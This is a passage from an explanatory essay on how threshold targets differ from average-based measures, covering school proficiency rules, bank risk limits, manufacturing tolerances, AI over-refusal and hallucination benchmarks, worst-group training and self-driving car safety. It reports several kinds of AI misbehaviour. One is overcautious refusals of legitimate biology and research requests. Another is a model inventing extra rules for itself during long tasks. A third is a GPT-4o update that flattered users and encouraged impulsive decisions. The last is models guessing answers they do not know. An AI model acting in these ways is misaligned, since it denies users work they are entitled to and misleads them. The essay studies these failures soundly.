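1. They took pupils who sat the fifth-grade test in 2001 and sorted them into ten equal groups (deciles) by their third-grade scores in 1999.
2. Within each group, they estimated how third-grade scores predicted fifth-grade scores.
3. They used those estimates to predict the 2002 scores of fifth graders with similar third-grade results.
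4. They averaged the difference between actual and predicted scores in each group.

Pupils in the third to ninth deciles did better than predicted in both subjects. The sixth decile gained most, at just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in mathematics. The two lowest deciles showed no gains, and the bottom one scored about 0.04 standard deviations below prediction in mathematics. Without the reform, pupils in these two deciles would have had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard. Results for the top decile were mixed.

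The proficiency line was near enough to the middle that the typical pupil gained and average scores rose. Pupils in the bottom tail lost out, although the No Child Left Behind Act was meant to help them. A threshold target doesn't necessarily protect the worst cases, because it directs effort to whichever cases are easiest to move across the line.

The researchers had no direct measure of teachers' effort, and higher scores on one test may not mean that pupils learned more in general. But when they compared the 2004 and 2005 cohorts, both tested under the new law, they did not find the pattern. They also cite case studies of schools that deliberately moved help to pupils near the passing score. In one newspaper report, a Maryland teacher described being told to cross off the pupils who would never pass and those who would pass anyway, then concentrate on the rest.

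An earlier Chicago reform helps explain why studies of low scorers can disagree. From 1996, the city judged schools by how many pupils reached national norms. Fifth graders tested in 1998 again gained in the middle of the distribution but not in either tail. Sixth graders' scores counted toward the same school target, but these pupils also had to reach a much lower cut-off to avoid summer school. Even those in the bottom decile had almost a 20% chance of reaching that cut-off in either subject.

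The sixth graders gained more than the fifth graders in every decile, and there was some evidence of gains even at the bottom. Sixth graders in the third and fourth deciles gained the equivalent of more than two months of schooling. This fits the idea that pupils and teachers respond to a standard that pupils can reach, although the threat of summer school also gave pupils a reason to work harder. An earlier analysis found almost no gain among the lowest 5%. The published version, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), also concludes that changing the standard changes which pupils get attention.

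Other research suggests that accountability can help disadvantaged pupils. Neal and Schanzenbach cite Hanushek and Raymond, who argued from national test data that accountability narrows racial gaps. Both findings could be right, because Chicago had few white pupils and its average score rose, so the gap between racial groups across Illinois could have narrowed while the lowest scorers in Chicago gained nothing. Neal and Schanzenbach also cite Lazear's argument that a narrow, predictable test can motivate people who find learning difficult, because they have a realistic chance of preparing for it.

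The model doesn't explain why fifth graders in the third decile gained under the 1996 reform, even though fewer than 5% of them would have been expected to reach the school standard. They may have benefited from better teaching of the whole class or from preparation for the next year's cut-off.

Raising the standard can put it out of reach for more pupils, so a stricter target doesn't always benefit the people it is meant to help. Some states responded by setting several cutoffs and giving schools partial credit for pupils who passed a lower one. This gives schools a reason to help more pupils, although they still get no credit for progress between two cutoffs.

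### Limits on a quantile of losses

A limit on a bank's value at risk requires large losses to be rare but doesn't restrict their size. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) modeled utility-maximizing investors and found that those under such a limit often take more risk than those without one, and so lose more when losses occur.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 outcomes are equally likely. Without a limit, an investor would lose 15 in each of 40 outcomes and 30 in each of ten others. A new rule caps the chance of losing more than 10 at 1%. The investor can comply by buying protection that cuts the 40 moderate losses to 10, which saves 200 in total. To pay for it, the investor accepts an extra loss of 20 in each of the ten worst outcomes.

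| Measure | No limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss over the 50 bad outcomes | 18 | 18 |
| Chance of losing more than 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Mean loss when it exceeds 10 | 18 | 50 |
| Expected loss beyond 10, over all outcomes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The investor has met the target and made the worst outcomes much worse. The other 950 outcomes don't change, so a bank's ordinary results wouldn't reveal the added risk. In real markets, the temptation to meet a target this way can be stronger, because protection against a crash is expensive and an investor can earn more by giving it up.

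Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead. In the example, a limit on the last row would not reward the investor for pushing losses further past the line. They also found that investors with value-at-risk limits make stock prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. These results are about idealised investors and don't show how often real banks behaved this way.

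The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks, later accepted part of this criticism. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) quotes the committee's statement that value at risk has weaknesses "including its inability to capture" tail risk. The committee proposed replacing value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

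For normally distributed losses, the two figures are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. When extreme losses are more common, expected shortfall is higher, by about 11% under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails. The change therefore raises the figure only slightly for a bank with mild risks, and more for a bank exposed to rare, large losses. Expected shortfall is also sub-additive, so regulators can add up the figures for a bank's separate positions to get an upper limit on its total expected shortfall.

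The new measure is harder to check than value at risk, and the committee asked what problems banks would have in testing it against actual results. A supervisor can check a 99% value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Even this test is weak, because if losses exceed the figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, there is still a 44% chance of seeing four or fewer such days in a year.

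To check expected shortfall, the supervisor also has to know whether the losses on the worst days were as large as predicted. The worst 2.5% of a year's trading days is only about six days. If the losses on those days were 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 12, the mean would be 4, but only 2.4 without the largest loss. Embrechts and colleagues say neither measure can be estimated accurately far into the tail.

A precise risk figure can give false comfort. Embrechts and colleagues quote a US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" trades, which says that a new value-at-risk model halved the portfolio's reported risk and masked how much the portfolio had changed. A bank that chose its own model could lower its reported expected shortfall in the same way. They also quote a former employee of the British bank HBOS, who said that the bank's outside adviser had estimated that an event would happen once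 in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years, but the event happened a year and a half later.

These objections are good reasons not to trust a reported number very far, but they don't make value at risk a better target. Value at risk is easier to check because it leaves out the size of the worst losses, but that omission also makes it easy to exploit.

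### Tolerances and distance from the target

Manufacturers traditionally set an upper and a lower limit for each part and count the parts that fall outside. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi argued that a part's cost to society grows steadily as it departs from its ideal value. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give his loss function for a part with an ideal size m and an actual size y:

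L = k × (y − m)².

The constant k is the loss at the tolerance limit divided by the square of the tolerance. Suppose a resistor should measure 5 ohms, plus or minus 0.10, and one at the limit causes a loss of $0.30. Then k is 0.30 / 0.10² = 30, in dollars per square ohm. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes inspection and one of 5.101 fails, but their losses are almost identical, at about $0.29 and $0.31. A resistor of 5.05 ohms causes a loss of $0.075.

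The mean loss over many parts is

k × [σ² + (μ − m)²],

where σ² is the variance of the parts and μ is their mean. A factory can therefore reduce the loss by making its parts more alike or by moving their average closer to the ideal. Both changes improve typical parts, and usually reduce the number outside the limits too.

Riemer (2002) summarises the standard illustration, a comparison of two Sony television factories. At one factory, colour density was spread evenly between the limits, so no set was defective. At the other, it followed a bell curve centred near the target. Customers were happier with the second factory's sets, and its warranty costs were lower.

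Suppose a set at the limit causes a loss of $9. Under Taguchi's formula, an even spread between the limits gives a mean loss of $3. If the second factory's standard deviation is a third of the distance from target to limit, its mean loss is $1, even though about 2.7 sets in every 1,000 fall outside the limits. A defect count would wrongly favor the first factory, whose mean loss is three times as large.

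These figures come from the formula, not from Sony. Riemer's account, written for an accounting course, gives no date, sample size, satisfaction scores, warranty costs or original source for the comparison. The factories may also have differed in other ways that affected customers. The story illustrates how two distributions can differ inside the same limits, but it is weak evidence that switching to Taguchi's measure improves products.

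A second anecdote shows how parts that all pass inspection can fail once assembled. Rip Stauffer, who worked at Ford in the 1970s, described it in a comment on *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function* (Levinson, 2024). Workers set their machines at the high end of the tolerance and let tool wear bring the dimensions down to the low end. One day they assembled acceptable parts from opposite ends of their tolerances, and the assembly seized after about 40 seconds.

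Levinson criticises the quadratic form itself as a one-size-fits-all model for cases where nobody has modelled how likely failure is. When parts vary little, the formula overstates the loss and can lead manufacturers to spend too much on precision.

One of Maghsoodloo and colleagues' examples has this problem. They compare cables from two suppliers, all of which meet the required strength of 1.4 units. Using the version of the formula for qualities where higher is better, they assign a loss of $5,000 to a cable exactly at the limit. The mean loss per cable is then about $3,855 for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. But a cable of strength 1.8 would be assigned a loss of $3,025 even if it never broke. The ranking of the suppliers may be right, but the dollar amounts come from an assumed curve, not from recorded failures.

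The formula can also understate severe failures. It assigns a part twice as far from its target as the limit allows only four times the loss of a part at the limit, whether the part causes a rattle or a fatal accident. In the bell-curve factory, sets outside the limits account for only about 3% of the total loss. Manufacturers who know that failures beyond some point are dangerous need a steeper penalty there or a separate limit.

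### What decided the effect on the typical case

Typical results improved most clearly when the easiest way to meet the target was to fix a cause shared by good and bad cases, as with the cap on emissions. When no such fix was practical, the position of the threshold mattered more. Chicago's proficiency threshold helped pupils in the middle because they were near it, while a threshold far out in the tail gives typical cases little direct help. Counting the severity of losses past the threshold removes the reward for pushing losses there, but doesn't by itself help typical cases. These examples differ in many other ways, so this ordering is a judgement rather than an estimate.

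| Target | Shared cause addressed? | Line or continuous penalty | Severity counted? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme hourly ozone readings | Partly, through lower emissions | Line | No | Disputed: medians may not have improved |
| Cap on nitrogen oxides | Yes | Continuous, through permits | Yes, by the ton | Mean summer ozone fell about 6% |
| PM10 at the dirtiest monitor | Little sign of it | Line | No | No detectable change |
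| Proficiency, Chicago fifth grade | Perhaps, through class teaching | Line | No | Middle gained, bottom did not |
| Proficiency and a lower cut-off, Chicago sixth grade | Perhaps, through class teaching | Two lines | No | Middle gained more, with some gains at the bottom |
| Value at risk | No, in theory | Line | No | Not measured; rare losses can grow |
| Expected shortfall | Not established | Continuous within the tail | Yes | Not measured |
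| Parts outside tolerance | Not necessarily | Line | No | Parts can sit anywhere within the limits |
| Taguchi's quadratic loss | Yes, by reducing variation | Continuous | Yes, by an assumed curve | Parts move closer to the target |

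## What AI developers have done under each kind of measure

AI companies publish scores but rarely say what they changed to get them. A gap between two models, such as the one in Gray Swan's cheating rates, therefore doesn't show how either developer responded to a measure. Experiments that change only one part of training are better evidence, but few exist. Much of the other evidence is before-and-after figures for single products and companies' own accounts of their decisions.

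### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A developer can cut harmful answers by making its model refuse more often, but the model may then also refuse safe requests, which is called over-refusal. Early tests of over-refusal, including XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), used safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran these tests and two others on 21 open-weight models, most of them small or old by now. Two of the larger models also labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

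| Model, on OR-Bench | Answers harmful requests unsafely | Refuses safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Qwen did better than Llama on both, and Airavata did badly on both. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there could still be a moderate trade-off. Comparing developers also tells us little about the choice each one faces, because a skilled developer can beat a careless one on both rates and still have to accept more refusals to reduce its own harmful answers further.

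Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to that choice because it gives both rates for the same models in two settings. The first is the API, which software developers use, with no standing instructions. The second is the claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds instructions that include safety rules.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, app | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, app |
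|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers in the app than through the API, but they also refused more safe requests. The comparison is imperfect because the API figures for Opus 5 mix runs with and without extended reasoning, while the app always uses it. Still, this pattern would be expected if the safety instructions reduced harmful answers but also made the models refuse more safe requests.

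For Opus 5, the rate of harmful answers fell by 2.2 percentage points and the rate of needless refusals rose by 0.38 points. These rates come from two separate test sets, and real users probably send far more safe requests than harmful ones, so the app probably adds more needless refusals than it prevents harmful answers. If 1 in 100 requests on sensitive subjects is harmful, the app prevents 22 harmful answers per 100,000 such requests and adds about 376 needless refusals, or 17 for each harmful answer prevented. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it adds about 170 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

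A better model can still improve on both harmful answers and refusals of safe requests. Through the API, Fable 5 gave fewer harmful answers than Sonnet 5 and almost never refused a safe request. Within the Sonnet line, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests of Claude's coding tool, but also refused more safe ones. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) also report a trade-off in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They paired each of 1,235 adversarial requests on national security and public safety with a harmless request on the same topic, and tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

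Two experiments suggest that common fixes mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes several ways of training an agent that acts for one party while dealing with others. None of the resulting models had both few leaks and few needless refusals, and five further checks, including more training data and more reinforcement learning, didn't produce one that did. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports on nine models that users nudged towards better or worse moral judgements. An added instruction made the models resist harmful nudges but reduced their response to helpful ones by about the same amount. Both papers call the limit structural, but they tested too few methods to support that conclusion, and OpenAI had already reported better results from a different method in 2025.

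### Filters outside the model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal".

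Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early data, which showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the outside testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Outside evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks.

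These figures are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking. Over-refusal has a bad tail of its own, since a biologist could lose nearly everything even though the average session lost almost nothing. Anthropic's published over-refusal rates don't capture this tail because the company measures them without the extra safeguards in its products. Fable 5 isn't unusual in refusing scientists. *RefusalBench* (2026) found three models that refused more than half of a set of biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

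Anthropic has since reduced how often the filters intervene. An August update cut switches on biology questions by 85%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's announcement. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's first trials. Anthropic credits the August improvement to classifiers that distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones more accurately. That may be right, but making the filters less strict would also have reduced blocks. To know which happened, outsiders would need the share of dangerous requests that the filters caught before and after each change.

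Anthropic also tried hidden restrictions on some requests about language-model research, to stop rivals from using Fable 5 to build competing models. It withdrew them on 10 June, after two days, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which the company explained that it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false alarms. Visible safeguards are easier for users to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms for a while. The hidden version would have done better on a public score that counted only false alarms, but Anthropic itself called it the wrong choice.

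Counting refusals also misses caution that gives the user a worse result without a refusal. According to Infobae, Anthropic has admitted that Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 sometimes make up extra rules for themselves during long tasks and keep following them after they have stopped being useful.

### From refusing to a safe partial answer

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why this was brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the blunter one, although the same information would have answered both.

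For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the answer instead of the request. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, a useful general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a full answer with dangerous instructions has h = 1 and s = 0. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. The model therefore does best with the general answer, whereas a reward for safety alone would rate it no higher than the refusal.

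This reward still has an average-case weakness. It can't fall below zero, so a catastrophic answer is penalized no more than any other clear violation. The model would get a higher average reward from a full answer than from the general answer whenever the full answer's chance of being a violation was below 40%. Developers who want to rule out rare disasters would need a larger penalty for them or a separate safeguard.

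Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects, with four answers to each. On dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose could be innocent or harmful, the new training made answers safer and slightly more helpful. On openly malicious prompts, safety was about the same overall, with a small decline for illicit activities. Helpfulness on those prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain may just reflect better refusals, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety information scores 2.

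The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the new method's effect.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

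| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

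This is the best evidence in the AI literature reviewed here that a developer can reduce harmful answers without making its model less useful. In the effort model, judging the output was a shared fix. But the evidence comes from the company that built the system, and about 36,000 answers per model are too few to learn much about failures rarer than 1 in 10,000.

### When users liked a harmful update

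In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the favourable ratings.

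A larger trial with the same ratings probably wouldn't have helped. People often like being agreed with, so a user might well have given the model a thumbs-up for encouraging a bad decision. Averaging can hide a rare harm among many good outcomes, but here the harm itself could be counted as a success, so a tail measure built from the same ratings would have had the same flaw.

OpenAI responded by making behaviour such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These are commitments about process, so they don't show how well later launches went. They follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice in one respect, because a good score on the easily measured task is no longer enough to approve a launch.

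### Rare crises and a chatbot for everyone

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

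The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes suicidal thoughts and indirect signs. With about 700 million weekly users, as in mid-2025, 0.15% is just over a million people a week. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen users would include one or two of them on average.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly, and that its detector has to produce some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

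OpenAI estimated that its October update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines in real traffic by 65% for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the underlying rates. On deliberately difficult test conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, because the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The tests help show engineers what to fix, but the 8% of test answers that were still unacceptable isn't an estimate of how often a person in crisis gets a bad answer.

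None of these figures measures how much the extra caution burdened everyone else. Altman had admitted that burden, as Axios reported two weeks earlier, but he gave no numbers. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Soon Roll Back Some Of Its Most Controversial Changes* reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions over the restrictions, which is evidence of the burden but not of its size.

Altman planned to relax the restrictions by setting different rules for different users. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Altman then promised adults more freedom, including erotica for verified adults from December. According to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, OpenAI began estimating users' ages worldwide in January 2026 but delayed the adult mode twice. Tom’s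 Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who said in March that the company wanted to work on what was "a higher priority for more users".

The Insider's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives other reasons. OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan, and at one stage the age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of the 100 million users under 18 each week. Separate rules for adults and minors can spare most adults the restrictions meant to protect a few vulnerable users, but they fail to protect any minor whom the age check mistakes for an adult.

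OpenAI then launched a separate mode for teenagers in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. That is a small number of accounts, but repeated failures are still informative because the alerts are meant for such cases.

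### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the well-known tests that do this. If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores higher on average by always guessing.

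Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

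| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 50%, penalty 1 | t = 75%, penalty 3 | t = 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Suppose two models each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and would get 20% of the others right by guessing. The one that guesses gets 68 right and 32 wrong, while the one that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong. The guessing model scores higher on plain accuracy, by 68 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the abstaining model scores higher, by 60 to 36.

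The penalty makes an average score reflect how bad an error is, and the confidence threshold t can be set to suit the use. A quiz player might set it near zero, and a pharmacist far above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up facts can't do much while those benchmarks all still reward guessing.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers. In October and November 2026, it reported how often each model had guessed instead of declining, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is easy to game if used alone, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

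Artificial Analysis's main index is harder to game. The company says the index runs from −100 to 100, doesn't penalise refusals, and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 leads on plain accuracy, with 68%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of questions wrong and declined about 10%.

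| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Share of unknown answers guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | About 59% | About 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | About 65% | About 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | About 22% | About 69% |

Ranking these models by accuracy reverses their order. The calculation also suggests that Fable 5.1 guesses more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a reported rate of 59%. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, so a customer who checks every answer might still prefer it. A customer who can't check would be better off with Gemini.

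Scoring rules may not have caused these differences. Google, for example, may have trained its models to admit ignorance for reasons unrelated to this index. But the direction of Anthropic's recent change fits the theory. The company found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers could adjust the size of the reward to choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer wrong answers. Models seem to respond to this incentive much as the formula predicts.

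### Training for the worst group

Developers can also build a tail target into training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, Σ w × L, where w is a group's share of the examples and L is its mean loss. A group that makes up 1% of the data then has 1% of the influence. Worst-group training instead minimises the largest of the group losses:

minimise over models: max over groups of L.

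The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses after each batch, and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Training therefore focuses most on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested models on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). The first was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. Waterbirds on land made up about 1% of the training pictures, and ordinary models often misclassified them. The second was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another.

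| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 46 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by about one. The new objective wasn't enough by itself, because large networks could memorize nearly every training example. This brought the training loss close to zero for every group and left the worst-group objective with little to improve. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% until the researchers also added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early.

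Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023), trained image models in the ordinary way and then retrained only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This took less computation than worst-group training. It worked about as well, which suggests that the ordinary models had already learned the useful features but were relying on misleading ones. Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-group objective to language models in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They trained on the opinions of people from different countries and improved results for the groups the model had served worst.

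These are controlled comparisons, so they show that targeting the worst group's performance can improve it a lot with little loss in average performance. But someone has to define the groups beforehand and label at least some examples. The rare groups in the bird and hair tasks also made up about 1% of the data, which makes them about 10,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million failure.

Current language models have similar gaps between groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that, on one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, an earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. A developer that tracked only the overall rates would have no reason to fix either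 problem.

### Self-driving cars and the choice of human driver

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of an AI system judged by its tail failure rate. Waymo's reported crash rates imply about three serious-injury crashes over its driverless miles to June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 57 over the same distance in the same areas. If Waymo's count is three, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and the upper end is still about 85% below the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, although errors in the human benchmark could change its size.

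Showing that a fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers takes far more driving. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three the fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. If the fleet has a single fatal crash, the distance rises to about 470 million miles. A company planning such a test would also want a good chance of passing it, and the distance this takes depends on how safe its cars really are.

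| True fatal crash rate, compared with human drivers | Miles for an 80% chance of showing it is lower |
|---|---|
| 20% lower | About 14 billion |
| 50% lower | About 2 billion |
| 80% lower | About 630 million |

These distances assume a one-sided 5% test and an exactly known human rate, so real comparisons would require more driving. Regulators who waited for proof that the cars cause fewer deaths could keep a fleet much safer than human drivers off the road for years. Serious-injury crashes are a reasonable substitute while evidence on deaths accumulates, provided the cars don't fail in some unusual way that kills people without also causing many injuries.

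The result also depends on which human drivers the cars have to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. About three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver, so leaving those deaths out would lower the benchmark from 1 death per 100 million miles to about 0.7. The cars would then need to drive about 430 million miles without a fatal crash, instead of 300 million.

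In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated a sober driver who always watches the danger, and placed this driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes that another driver had started, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is weak evidence that the software avoids more crashes than such a driver would, because the set of crashes was small and Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

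The average driver is the right benchmark for total deaths if driverless cars replace a typical mix of drivers. Any fleet that beats the average then saves lives, and delaying it until it meets a higher standard leads to more deaths. But a robotaxi often replaces a sober professional, and a careful driver who switches to a car only slightly better than average ends up less safe. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for Waymo's serious-injury record. If careful drivers had half the average crash rate, they would have had about 28 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, far more than Waymo's three. The choice matters much more for a new company whose cars are only 20% safer than the average driver, because they would still be clearly less safe than a careful driver.

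## Setting a target and reporting the result

The choice of human driver is one of several that can determine whether the same record passes or fails. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that gives a pass, so developers should make nearly all of them before the test.

### The procedure in order

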